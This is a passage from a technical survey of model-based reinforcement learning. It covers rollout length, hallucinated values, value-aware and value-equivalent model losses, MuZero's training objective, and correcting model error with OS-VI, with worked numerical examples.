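Janner and colleagues also tested rollout length. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule increased $k$ from 1 to 15 during training, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, although Janner and colleagues judged the model accurate enough for them. At 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. When they added value expansion to SAC, a single modelled step was again hard to beat. One-step rollouts have no compounding error and don't look far ahead, so much of the gain must come from something else.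 One candidate is that the model, unlike a replay buffer, can predict what would happen if the current policy acted in an old state.

More recent work still branches rollouts but adapts their length. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) stops rollouts before they leave the region where the model's uncertainty is low, and proves an improvement bound in which only model errors inside that region count.

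### Values of states that don't exist

A predicted state that is close to a real one can still harm learning if its value is arbitrary. The agent rarely or never visits such a state, so its value depends on the initial weights and on how the network generalises. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) call these values hallucinated and hypothesise that updating real states towards the values of simulated states harms the policy.

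Their test environment, Borderworld, is a grid with a goal worth 1, surrounded by a border that the agent can't enter. Moving west lowers the $x$-coordinate by one almost everywhere, so a neural network is likely to predict the same change next to the border, where the agent actually stays in place. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and all values start at 1, a common way to encourage exploration. The true value of a state ten moves from the goal is 0.39. The model's target for moving into the border is $0.9 \cdot 1 = 0.9$, so the agent prefers moving into the border to heading for the goal. Real experience never corrects the value of the border cell, because the agent never reaches it.

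Aminmansour and colleagues compare four forms of Dyna, which differ in whether the model runs forwards or backwards and in whether targets span one step or the whole rollout.

| Model and target | Where the target bootstraps | Exposure to hallucinated values |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one step | the next predicted state | yes, though longer rollouts may slowly correct it |
| Forward, multi-step | the last predicted state | yes, and planning never updates that state's value |
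| Backward, one step | the state just before in the backward rollout | none on the first step, possible after that |
| Backward, multi-step | the real state where the rollout began | none |

In the last combination, which was new, the agent starts from a real state, predicts a chain of predecessors, and updates the value of each one using the predicted rewards plus the value of the real state. In Borderworld with an imperfect model, this was the only one of the four forms that did not fail. The same pattern appeared in three classic benchmarks that were not designed to show it.

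This is good evidence that where a target bootstraps matters, separately from how accurate the model is. But a backward model depends on the policy that collected its data. Aminmansour and colleagues kept that policy fixed, which an agent that improves its policy as it learns can't do. Updates to fictional predecessors can also affect real states through shared weights, though Aminmansour and colleagues expect this to do less harm than bootstrapping from a fictional state.

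### Value expansion with a perfect simulator

If compounding error were the main limit on rollouts, a perfect model should remove that limit. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the environment's own simulator. They used five control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to making the Halfcheetah robot run, with rollouts of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps and nine random seeds each.

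Nearly all variants performed best at about five steps. More steps did not help and sometimes reduced performance, with both the perfect simulator and the learned model. At equal lengths, the simulator was only slightly better than the learned model. Retrace, which builds multi-step targets from stored real transitions and down-weights actions the current policy wouldn't take, performed about as well as either and ran up to 15 times faster at five steps.

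Palenicek and colleagues also tested whether the pattern arose because longer rollouts make targets noisier. The pattern did not change when they used a deterministic policy, which removes the noise because the simulator is also deterministic, or when they averaged each target over 10 or 30 rollouts.

The formula for the target explains part of the result. At a discount of 0.99, the weight on the bootstrapped value is still 0.95 after five steps and 0.74 after 30. Even a perfect rollout therefore replaces only a small part of the target, and the agent still depends mostly on its own value estimates. This explains why the gains are small, but not why long rollouts sometimes hurt performance.

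The harm has a clearer cause in agents that use the rollout to train the policy directly, by computing how a small change in each action would change the predicted return. This computation multiplies the sensitivities of all the steps together, so the gradients can grow with rollout length, much as $K^n$ does in the bound on state error. On Halfcheetah, the gradients exploded from 3 steps onwards with the perfect simulator, but only from 20 with the learned model, probably because the simulator reproduces abrupt contacts with the ground that a neural network smooths over.

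*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) also concludes that a perfect model doesn't substantially raise sample efficiency. Both studies concern continuous control with deterministic dynamics and compare a perfect model with learned models that were already good, so they don't show that a poor model would be harmless.

### Dyna-style failures in continuous control

Palenicek and colleagues left Dyna-style methods out of their study because they thought these would obviously benefit from a perfect model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested this and found a smaller benefit than expected.

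One study compared MBPO with SAC, which is MBPO without the predicted transitions. With one-step rollouts and six seeds per task, MBPO consistently beat SAC on six OpenAI Gym tasks. With the same settings on 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, MBPO's results ranged from matching SAC to learning nothing. On six of those tasks, it never outperformed a random policy, while SAC began learning immediately. ALM, a Dyna-style method with a different base algorithm, also failed on the six tasks the study examined most closely, but did well on them when it trained only on real transitions.

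Model error was clearly part of the problem. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured it as the size of the prediction error relative to the size of the true next observation and reward. It settled well below 25 per cent in the Gym tasks, but above 25 per cent in the six failures and above 100 per cent in the hopper tasks, which is worse than predicting zero for everything. These are one-step errors on the training data, so compounding did not contribute to them. Larger networks, more training and other settings reduced the error in the two tasks where they were tested, but did not improve the policy.

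They then replaced the model with the true simulator, restarted from states in the replay buffer. MBPO now learned in tasks where it had failed completely, but in four of the six tasks tested, it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. Model error therefore can't be the whole explanation. The one-feature example showed that correct next states don't guarantee convergence if the starting states are sampled in the wrong proportions, but the experiment doesn't establish that such sampling was the cause here.

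The number of updates may also hurt MBPO's performance. MBPO makes 20 per real step, while SAC normally makes one. Heavy training on limited data can make value estimates very inaccurate and leave a network less able to learn from new data. MBPO's value estimates were often far too low with the learned model, and much less so with the perfect one. Keeping the value network's outputs bounded reduced the problem, but MBPO still couldn't consistently beat SAC.

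Resetting the policy and value networks every 20,000 steps had a larger effect. It raised MBPO from random performance to well above ordinary SAC in both tasks with a four-legged robot. Resetting the model instead made no difference. But SAC with resets significantly outperformed MBPO on most tasks.

### A little model data

In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in the same control suite. Their method uses a learned model to stabilize heavy replay and works on the dog and humanoid tasks, which are among the hardest in the suite.

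Voelcker and colleagues start from the problem that value targets depend on the current policy's actions, which the replay buffer may not contain. For linear value functions, they split the matrix that governs stability into two parts. The first corresponds to evaluating the policies that collected the data and is stable. The second is proportional to the difference between those policies and the current one, and has no guaranteed sign.

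To see whether this matters for neural networks, they trained a model-free agent to make a simulated dog walk. They held back 5% of the transitions, reset the simulator to those states, and let the current policy choose the action. The value error was larger on the held-back transitions than on the training data, and largest for the current policy's actions. The agent also overestimated values, more so when it made 8 or 16 updates per real step instead of one.

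MAD-TD replaces five per cent of each training batch with one-step model predictions that start in the same stored states but use the current policy's action. By default, it makes eight updates per real step. Over ten seeds per task, the early overestimation disappeared. In the dog tasks, performance improved or held steady as the number of updates increased, but without the model data it stagnated or fell. Periodic resets barely helped MAD-TD, while BRO, a strong model-free agent, couldn't perform reliably without them.

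Even a five per cent share of modelled updates can be enough for convergence near the edge of stability. In the one-feature example, let the two feature values stand for two state-action pairs, the second of which appears too rarely in the buffer. If 70 per cent of the updates are at the first pair, $A$ is −0.03 and the weight diverges. Replacing five per cent of all updates with modelled ones at the second pair raises $A$ to 0.02, and the weight converges. This works even if the model is fairly inaccurate. The true probability of moving to the first pair is 0.5, and any modelled value above about 0.27 is enough.

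Two further experiments support this reading. When the model-generated data used random actions instead of the policy's, performance dropped to that of the agent without such data, so extra data helps only if it covers the missing actions. Shrinking the model made performance steadily worse, though even a network with 64 hidden units gave some benefit. However, the comparison agent isn't fully model-free, because it too learns its internal features by predicting future states.

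Cutting the synthetic share of MBPO's training data from 95 to five per cent might not prevent it from failing. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied the share, even a minimal amount of synthetic data severely hurt MBPO on humanoid-stand. MAD-TD also differs from MBPO in other ways. It predicts learned features instead of raw observations, trains its model partly on the values of the predicted states, and has a value network built to resist divergence. No experiment has yet separated the effects of these factors.

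### Predicting several steps at once

If errors compound because predictions become inputs, a model could avoid this by predicting several steps ahead without feeding its predictions back in. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposed a model that takes a state and a sequence of $h$ actions and directly returns the state after the last action. Learning a separate model for each $h$ requires a lot of training, and two papers from 2026 each use a single network that predicts a whole segment of a trajectory.

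Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines all the steps of a trajectory together. Segments have to be short because generating them takes a lot of computation, so steering the generation towards high reward ignores rewards that come after the segment ends. In their example, this favours a three-step segment with a good immediate reward over one that leads to a reward of 10 just after it ends. They instead steer by the agent's advantage estimates, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average and so include later rewards. On four simulated-robot tasks, this earned higher returns than an earlier diffusion method and two model-free ones, in some cases twice as high. These results don't show how much of the gain comes from less compounding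 error. Steering also favours trajectories that reach certain states, and when transitions are random, this can change how often each outcome of an action appears, as prioritised replay does.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) introduces CMPO, in which the policy proposes a sequence of actions and a single call to the model returns the features of all the resulting states. Training the policy therefore no longer requires multiplying sensitivities through repeated model calls, which is where the gradients exploded in the experiments by Palenicek and colleagues. On 19 humanoid tasks with 61-dimensional actions and three seeds each, Song and colleagues report that CMPO had the best average performance among the methods compared, which included SAC and DreamerV3. They also used it to make a real four-legged robot walk on two legs.

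The future is no easier to predict in a single model call. If the real dynamics amplify differences by a factor of 1.2 per step, a difference in the starting state can grow up to 38-fold over 20 steps, and the network has to learn that sensitivity directly. The policy also commits to each chunk of actions in advance, so its objective doesn't account for how it could react to unexpected states. CMPO limits the harm by executing only the first action of each chunk and then choosing a new chunk. It also trains its value function on one-step targets from real transitions, so model error can lead the policy to choose worse actions but never enters a value target directly.

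## Training a model to get values right

Most of the models described so far learn to predict next states, or their features, as accurately as possible. But a value target uses only the average value of the next state, so prediction errors don't matter unless they change that average.

Suppose the machine also has an indicator lamp. It lights at random in two thirds of the hours the machine runs and affects nothing else. The table gives the probability of each next state after a fast hour, for the real machine and three wrong models.

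| | Real machine | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, lamp on | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Running, lamp off | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Broken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Log-likelihood lost per observation | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Value of "always fast" when running | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.71 | 12.5 |

Models A and B fit the data equally well. Model A is wrong only about the lamp, so planning with it gives the right values. Model B puts the breakdown probability at 0.5, which makes "always slow" look better. Model C fits the data about five times worse than either but is harmless. A small prediction error can also be harmful, as when a predicted Pong screen is nearly right but lacks the ball.

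### Likelihood and reward in practice

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) measured how closely a model's likelihood tracks the reward a planner earns with it. They trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of the Halfcheetah robot. The planner tended to earn more reward with models that had a higher likelihood on data from expert behaviour, though with a lot of scatter. There was no clear trend between reward and likelihood on data spread over the whole state space.

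They also tried to make a good model bad without lowering its likelihood. Starting from a cart-pole model that yielded a reward of 176, they searched for new weights in its last layer, which holds about one per cent of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model with a high likelihood can still be bad, but because the search was designed to do damage, it doesn't show that ordinary training tends to find such models.

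As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near the expert's trajectory. This helped in cart-pole when data were scarce, but an agent that already knows the best trajectory has little need for a model. Three years later, in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) still called the best way to learn a model an unresolved question. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's 2024 experiments also suggest that it is unresolved, since reducing the model's error did not improve the policy.

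### Value-aware model learning

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call it overkill to fit a model by likelihood, because likelihood ignores the decision problem. Value-aware model learning (VAML) instead penalises errors in the expected next value:

$$\mathcal L(\hat P) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\max_{V \in \mathcal V}\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,V(s')\Big|^2\Big].$$

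The agent fits the model before it plans, when it doesn't yet know which value function it will need. The loss therefore uses the maximum error over a class $\mathcal V$ of functions, for example all the value functions that the agent can represent.

What the model has to learn depends on how large this class is. If $\mathcal V$ contains only functions that ignore the lamp, models A and C have zero loss and model B doesn't. If it contains every function up to some size, the maximum is proportional to the summed absolute difference between the two distributions, so the model has to learn the whole distribution. If it contains only smooth functions, the maximum is the Wasserstein distance. If the values are linear in some features, only the error in the average next features matters, so an expectation model is enough.

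A small loss gives a bound on the value error. Suppose the rewards are known, $\mathcal V$ contains the policy's value function in the model, and the expected next value is off by at most $\epsilon$ for every function in $\mathcal V$. Then the second form of the error identity gives

$$|\hat V(s) - V(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains only the model's own value function, $\epsilon$ for model B is $0.25 \cdot (10.71 - 8.57) = 0.54$. The new bound is then 2.14 and the actual error is 1.79, whereas the simulation lemma's bound is 15. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function with values between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the new bound becomes the simulation lemma's bound. Farahmand and colleagues' own theorem instead bounds the loss for a model fitted to a finite sample.

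IterVAML, Farahmand's iterated version from 2018, doesn't need the maximum. The agent fits a model to predict the expected next value under its current estimate $V_k$, uses it for one round of value iteration, and then fits a new model for $V_{k+1}$. If each round's expected next values are within $\epsilon$ of the true ones, the values end up within $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true optimal values. Because the model keeps changing, they may keep moving within that range instead of converging.

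For some years, training neural network models to get values right did not work well. One difficulty is that many states have the same value, so a predicted state can have zero loss and look nothing like the real next state. When the value estimates change, the prediction becomes wrong. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore returns to squared error in the predicted state, but rescales it using the gradient of the value function. Errors in directions that hardly affect the value add little to the loss, but the prediction still has to stay near the real state.

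### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the set of models that would satisfy such a loss exactly. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

$$\hat T_\pi V = T_\pi V \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } V \in \mathcal V,$$

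where $T_\pi$ is the true Bellman operator for policy $\pi$ and $\hat T_\pi$ is the model's. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left.

A model that agrees with the true model on a few value functions and policies also agrees with it on many others. The Bellman updates under the learned and true models are both linear in the expected next value, so agreement on some functions implies agreement on all their weighted sums. Similarly, agreement for each policy that always takes the same action implies agreement for every policy. In a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and values that are linear in 20 features, an equivalent model has to get 200,000 averages right (one per state, action and feature) instead of ten million transition probabilities, and it is as good as the true model for an agent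 that can represent only such values.

The definition concerns a single update, so for planning to reach the same solution as in the true model, Grimm and colleagues also require that updating any function in $\mathcal V$ gives another function in $\mathcal V$. A weaker condition is enough if planning only has to converge to the right limit. The model that swapped torn belts and burnt motors did so, although it was equivalent at the optimal values but not at the earlier guesses.

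A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), drops the set of functions and requires only that each policy in $\Pi$ have its true value function in the model. If this holds for all deterministic policies, planning in the model finds an optimal policy.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. In their experiments, they trained models of restricted size on data from random actions, either by maximum likelihood or for value equivalence. The models trained for value equivalence led to better policies in two grid-like tasks and in cart-pole, and the advantage was largest for the most restricted models. This fits the theory, since a model with enough capacity can predict everything, including what matters for values.

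### How MuZero trains its model

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, from 2020, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and set records on Atari games. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe how it works:

1. An encoder network turns the current state into a latent state, a list of numbers that only the agent's own networks use.
2. The agent looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences. A dynamics network predicts the reward and the next latent state for each action tried. Another network estimates the latent state's value and gives a policy prior, a probability for each action that guides the search.
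3. The agent chooses its real action according to how often the search tried each one, and stores the result.
4. For training, it takes a stored segment of experience, encodes the first state, and runs the dynamics network for several steps with the recorded actions.
5. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the recorded one, the policy prior with the search's visit counts, and the predicted value with a value target. This target adds up $n$ recorded rewards and then bootstraps from the search's value estimate.
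6. It adds up all the errors and adjusts all the networks together.

This loss does not compare latent states with observations, so the model can ignore a flickering background. The value target starts with real rewards and ends with a search estimate discounted by $\gamma^n$, so model errors affect the target only through that estimate.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) puts MuZero's value loss and IterVAML into one family of losses. Each loss compares the value of the state the model predicts after $m$ steps with a target that starts from the real state at that time and uses $b$ real rewards before bootstrapping.

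| Method | Model steps $m$ | Real rewards in the target $b$ | What the loss trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IterVAML | 1 or more | 0 | the model |
| MuZero | 1 or more | 1 or more | the model and the values |
| Temporal-difference learning | 0 | 1 or more | the values |

### When the true model has the higher loss

Jiang gives a two-step task in which a MuZero-style loss favours a wrong model, however much data there is. Whatever the first action, the agent lands in state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0. In C, the rewards are reversed. The wrong model always predicts a third state, B, where either action earns 0.5. The data come from random actions, and the loss is the squared difference between predicted and recorded rewards when the model replays the recorded actions.

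With the true model, the predicted state is drawn independently of the real one. The two rewards differ by 1 in half of the cases, so the expected squared loss is 1/2. The wrong model is always off by 0.5, so its expected squared loss is only 1/4. But the best policy, which chooses left in A and right in C, earns 1 in reality and 0.5 in the wrong model.

The reason is a general fact about squared differences. If the prediction $\hat y$ and the observation $y$ are independent draws, then

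$$\mathbb{E}\,(\hat y - y)^2 = (\mathbb{E}\,\hat y - \mathbb{E}\,y)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat y) + \operatorname{Var}(y).$$

The model can't change the last term, but it can reduce the middle one by being less random than the environment.

Voelcker and colleagues' 2025 paper proves that the model-based losses in the family all have this problem when the model is stochastic and training compares single samples. In their terms, the losses are uncalibrated, which means that minimising them can select a model that is wrong by the standard the loss is supposed to stand for. The machine example shows how bad this can get. Let the model's breakdown probability be $p$, and keep the values at 12.5 and 10. The first two terms are then

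$$6.25\,(p-0.25)^2 + 6.25\,p\,(1-p) = 0.39 + 3.125\,p,$$

which is lowest at $p = 0$. The best model by this loss never breaks down, and planning with it values "always fast" at 15.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of the model's variance. The estimate requires at least two predictions from the same starting point, which are easy to get from a model. With the correction, only the first term still depends on $p$, and the minimum is at the true 0.25. In Jiang's task, the wrong model no longer has the lower loss, but both models score 1/4, so the corrected loss can't be used to rule out the wrong one. Both models predict the right average reward under random actions and differ only for policies that act differently in A and C.

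MuZero's loss also trains the value function, and the correction isn't enough for that part. Suppose the model is perfect and the agent runs the machine fast. The real next state is drawn independently of the model's prediction, so the target for the predicted state's value averages $0.75 \cdot 12.5 + 0.25 \cdot 10 = 11.875$, whether the model predicts "running" or "broken". This part of the loss therefore pulls the values of both states towards 11.875, although they should be 12.5 and 10. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and learning values by ordinary temporal-difference updates.

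On 1,000 small random decision processes, the correction reliably gave the lowest value error except when transitions were nearly deterministic. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on simulated humanoids but made less difference on simulated dogs. IterVAML-style training did at least as well as MuZero-style training, although earlier papers had called the IterVAML loss unstable.

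### An error that random data almost never expose

Jiang's other objection applies even when everything is deterministic. One example is a task of $H$ steps with two actions, left and right, in which only the last action matters. Ending with left earns 1 and ending with right earns 0. The real state at each step doesn't depend on earlier actions, but the wrong model's state records the whole sequence of actions. The model predicts the same rewards, except that going right at every step earns 100.

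Under random actions, an episode exposes this error with probability $2^{-H}$. For 20 steps that is about one in a million, so 10,000 episodes would have about a one per cent chance of revealing it. Yet the data cover the real task very well, because each action appears at each step in about half of the episodes. A planner that uses the model will choose right at every step and receive no reward.

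A likelihood loss would rule out this model almost immediately, because the model predicts the wrong state after the first "right". A loss based only on rewards can't rule it out until the data include the whole action sequence. Jiang admits that one could blame the data, which contain almost none of the states in the wrong model's tree, but notes that maximum likelihood needs far less data under the same conditions.

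The example is also less worrying for an agent that keeps collecting data. If it acts on the model, its first episode of going right every time earns 0 instead of the predicted 100, which exposes the error. MuZero collects data this way and trains on rollouts of only a few steps, with a value target at each step. The exponential requirement is a serious problem mainly when the data are fixed, or when the model overvalues so many sequences that the agent can't try them all.

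### MuZero's model and unfamiliar policies

He et al. tested how close MuZero's model comes to value equivalence. They trained 20 to 30 agents in each of three deterministic environments, the kind MuZero was designed for: cart-pole, a lunar lander and the Atari game Breakout. Over short horizons, the model predicted the rewards of the agent's own policy almost perfectly. The error grew steadily with the horizon, up to the 5 or 10 steps used in training, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected the data.

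The model's value predictions were less accurate for other policies. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence of actions, the larger the error in that sequence's predicted value. In cart-pole and the lunar lander, models from early in training badly mispredicted the values of the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't identify a good policy if the model undervalues it.

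To test the learned model on its own, He and colleagues replaced the value network in the search with random rollouts in the model. They also replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions. This search failed completely in the lunar lander and Breakout. With the policy prior restored, planning with the learned model improved on the prior alone in cart-pole and the lunar lander, but much less than planning with the true dynamics did. In Breakout, it didn't improve on the prior at all.

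The complete MuZero agent, with its value network, gained substantially from planning in all three environments. Jinke He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, and only to a limited extent by helping it find better policies than its current one.

### What limits the damage

If both the environment and the model are deterministic, the two variance terms are zero and the MuZero loss is calibrated. This case includes Go, chess and most standard benchmarks.

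*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proves that a deterministic model can get the values right even in a random environment. The model needs to return a state whose value equals the average value of the real next states. In the machine example, that value is 11.875. Neither "running" nor "broken" has this value, but if the states form a connected space and values change continuously, some state in between always does. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable model exists, for one step and one value function. Jiang's state B is such an in-between state, and it has the right value under random actions but the wrong value under the best policy.

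Many recent agents, including EfficientZero, add a second loss that trains the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the real next state. This loss provides a training signal before the value estimates are any good, and it would penalize Jiang's action-remembering model at the first wrong step. In the 2025 experiments, IterVAML was stable without it but made no real progress on the humanoid tasks.

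With squared error and random transitions, the added loss makes the model an expectation model of the encoding, which is enough only if values are linear in the encoding. The loss can also cause the kind of collapse that MR.Q guards against because, as Jiang points out, training can lower it by making the encoding easier to predict.

MuZero's search also avoids many of the model's mistakes. The policy prior steers it towards actions that the agent often takes, where the model's predictions are most accurate. In cart-pole, He and colleagues found smaller value errors along the simulated trajectories when the prior guided the search. The drawback is that the search rarely explores policies very different from the current one.

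### Training against the worst policy

A simulator that will be used to train new policies can't rely on a familiar policy to keep it out of trouble. Dann and colleagues therefore train the model to minimise its largest value error over all policies of interest:

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi\big|.$$

Dann and colleagues treat training as a game between the model and an adversary that looks for the policy whose value the model gets most wrong. Searching all policies directly would take too much computation, so they replace the adversary's problem with an ordinary reinforcement-learning task. This task uses the real transitions, and its reward for each state and action is the model's one-step error there, measured by the Wasserstein distance. If the model's values change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the largest value error is at most $\gamma L$ times the best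 return in this task. They call this result a duality, although the theorem gives only an upper bound.

In the resulting algorithm, a second network (the critic) estimates where the model is wrong, a policy collects data from those places in the real environment, and the model trains on that data. Dann and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the game, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the model, but the loss isn't convex in the weights of a neural network.

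The replacement also gives up part of the original aim, because the Wasserstein distance counts every error in the predicted state. The adversary would penalize even errors in predicting the static on a background television.

In five simulated control tasks, Dann and colleagues started with data that under-represented difficult regions, such as contacts with the ground. Their method reduced prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with maximum likelihood. In the pendulum task, the error in difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, as one would expect from a model that uses more of its capacity where errors matter. However, the maximum-likelihood model trained only on the initial data, whereas the new method collected more, so part of the gain may come from better data.

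A second experiment let both methods collect a million real steps. The baseline gathered data by maximising reward and fitted its model by likelihood. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator. Policies trained in their simulator came close to the best possible real return in all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's failed in three. Training policies this way is a harder test of a model than measuring its prediction error, and the difference is large, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of seeking out the model's mistakes.

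### Predicting the outcome instead of the run

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) goes further and drops the simulated states. It concerns AI agents that solve machine-learning tasks by writing many candidate programs, running them and keeping the best. A run can take hours, so some agents use a language model to predict how each program would perform. The paper instead trains a "world reward model", which takes two programs and directly outputs the probability that each would outscore the other.

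A predicted run is computed from the task description and the code, so it contains no information about the winner that these inputs lack. The best rule that uses the prediction therefore can't beat the best rule that uses the inputs directly. Planning with any learned model likewise adds computation but no data. The extra computation may still help a network of limited size, so this argument doesn't settle which approach works better in practice.

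Fitting a model by likelihood can lead to the wrong choice when most of the data is irrelevant to reward. Suppose a program's log consists of one bit for success and ten irrelevant bits, and a restricted model has to use a single probability for all eleven. The better program succeeds with probability 0.8 and its irrelevant bits are 1 with probability 0.1, while for the worse program these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. The best fit is $(0.8 + 10 \cdot 0.1)/11 = 0.16$ for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one, so choosing the program with the higher estimate always selects the worse one. Fitting the same model to the success bit alone leads to the correct choice.

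ForeCritic was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run. On 12,438 other pairs from the same 26 tasks, it picked the better program 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent before training and 53 to 62 per cent for general-purpose language models. On the 501 pairs in which neither program had appeared in training, it was right 71.5 per cent of the time.

ForeCritic saves time by skipping the simulation. Three existing agents that used it finished ten tasks 4.4 to 7.5 times faster on average. Two agents' mean scores changed by no more than 0.01, and the third's improved from 0.527 to 0.607. These averages come from a single run per task. All three agents scored lower than they had originally when they used a different selector that also skipped the simulation but was right only 56 per cent of the time.

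ForeCritic doesn't bootstrap, so its training is ordinary classification and avoids the problem of diverging values. But it can predict only what it was trained to predict, so it would need new labels if the scoring rule changed. With a model that predicted the whole run, researchers could apply the new rule to the existing predictions.

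## Correcting a wrong model with real transitions

A better training loss can make a model's errors less harmful but rarely removes them, and while they remain, planning with the model converges to the wrong values. If the agent can query the real system, it can measure the error in the model's value targets and correct for it while planning. The model then speeds up planning, but its errors don't change the values that planning converges to.

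### Moving the error into the reward

When a planner bootstraps from a value table $V$, a wrong transition model shifts its targets by $\gamma(\hat P - P)V$. Operator Splitting Value Iteration (OS-VI), which Rakhsha and colleagues introduced in the paper that contains the two-state chain, cancels this shift by changing the reward. For a fixed policy, each round has three steps:

1. Query the real system for the average next value $PV$ in every state.
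2. Compute the adjusted reward $\bar r = r + \gamma(P - \hat P)V$.
3. Solve the model with this reward, and use the result as the new $V$.

In one line, this is

$$V_k = (I - \gamma\hat P)^{-1}\big[\,r + \gamma(P - \hat P)V_{k-1}\,\big].$$

Only the first step needs the real system, so Rakhsha and colleagues count queries to that system but not the model's calculations. The real system could also be a slow but accurate simulator, with a fast, rough one as the model.

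The true values are a fixed point of this iteration for any model. If $V$ satisfies the true Bellman equation, then $r + \gamma PV = V$, so the bracket equals $V - \gamma\hat PV = (I - \gamma\hat P)V$, and solving the model gives $V$ again. There is no other fixed point, because multiplying both sides of the fixed-point equation by $I - \gamma\hat P$ cancels the $\hat P$ terms and leaves the true Bellman equation.

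Operator splitting value iteration (OS-VI) is named after a standard method for solving linear equations $Az = b$, which splits $A$ into $M - N$ and repeatedly solves $Mz_k = Nz_{k-1} + b$ for $z_k$. Ordinary value iteration uses $M = I$. OS-VI uses $M = I - \gamma\hat P$, so if the model $\hat P$ is accurate, each iteration removes most of the remaining error.

Subtracting the fixed-point equation from the update gives the error after each round:

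$$V_k - V = G\,(V_{k-1} - V), \qquad G = \gamma\,(I - \gamma\hat P)^{-1}(P - \hat P).$$

The iteration converges from every start exactly when the spectral radius of $G$ is below one. A simpler sufficient condition uses the row error $\epsilon_T$ from the simulation lemma. The inverse matrix can magnify an error by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so each round multiplies the largest value error by at most

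$$\gamma' = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{1-\gamma}.$$

OS-VI converges if $\gamma'$ is below one, and its guaranteed rate is better than value iteration's if $\epsilon_T$ is below $1-\gamma$. This second condition is strict, since at a discount of 0.99 the model may misplace at most about half a per cent of the probability in any state. Rakhsha and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee that averages the model error over states, so large errors in a few unimportant states don't ruin it. If each round also adds an error of up to $\epsilon$, for instance from an inexact solution, the values end up within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma')$ of the true ones.

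### The two-state chain, corrected

The table shows the largest value error in the two-state chain when every method starts from zero. Value iteration here uses the true transition matrix, so each sweep also needs one query per state.

| Rounds | Value iteration | OS-VI, close model | OS-VI, poor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.18 | 5.18 | 5.18 |
| 1 | 4.18 | 2.41 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 3.41 | 0 | 1.59 |
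| 3 | 2.82 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 |

The first round gives the model's uncorrected values, because a table of zeros produces no correction. The close model's two values are too high by the same amount, so their difference is right. The correction depends only on this difference, so it is already exact, and the second round removes the whole error.

With the poor model, each round after the first multiplies the error by 0.62, whereas value iteration's factor approaches 0.9. Neither result could have been predicted from the sufficient condition, since $\gamma'$ is 0.9 for the close model and 5.4 for the poor one. Like the simulation lemma, the condition does not account for the signs of the errors.

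### When the correction overshoots

OS-VI can also diverge. Keep the rewards and the discount, but suppose that the real system moves to either state with probability 0.5, while the model stays where it is with probability 0.9. The true values are −3.25 and −1.75. Starting from zero, OS-VI produces the following values:

| Round | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
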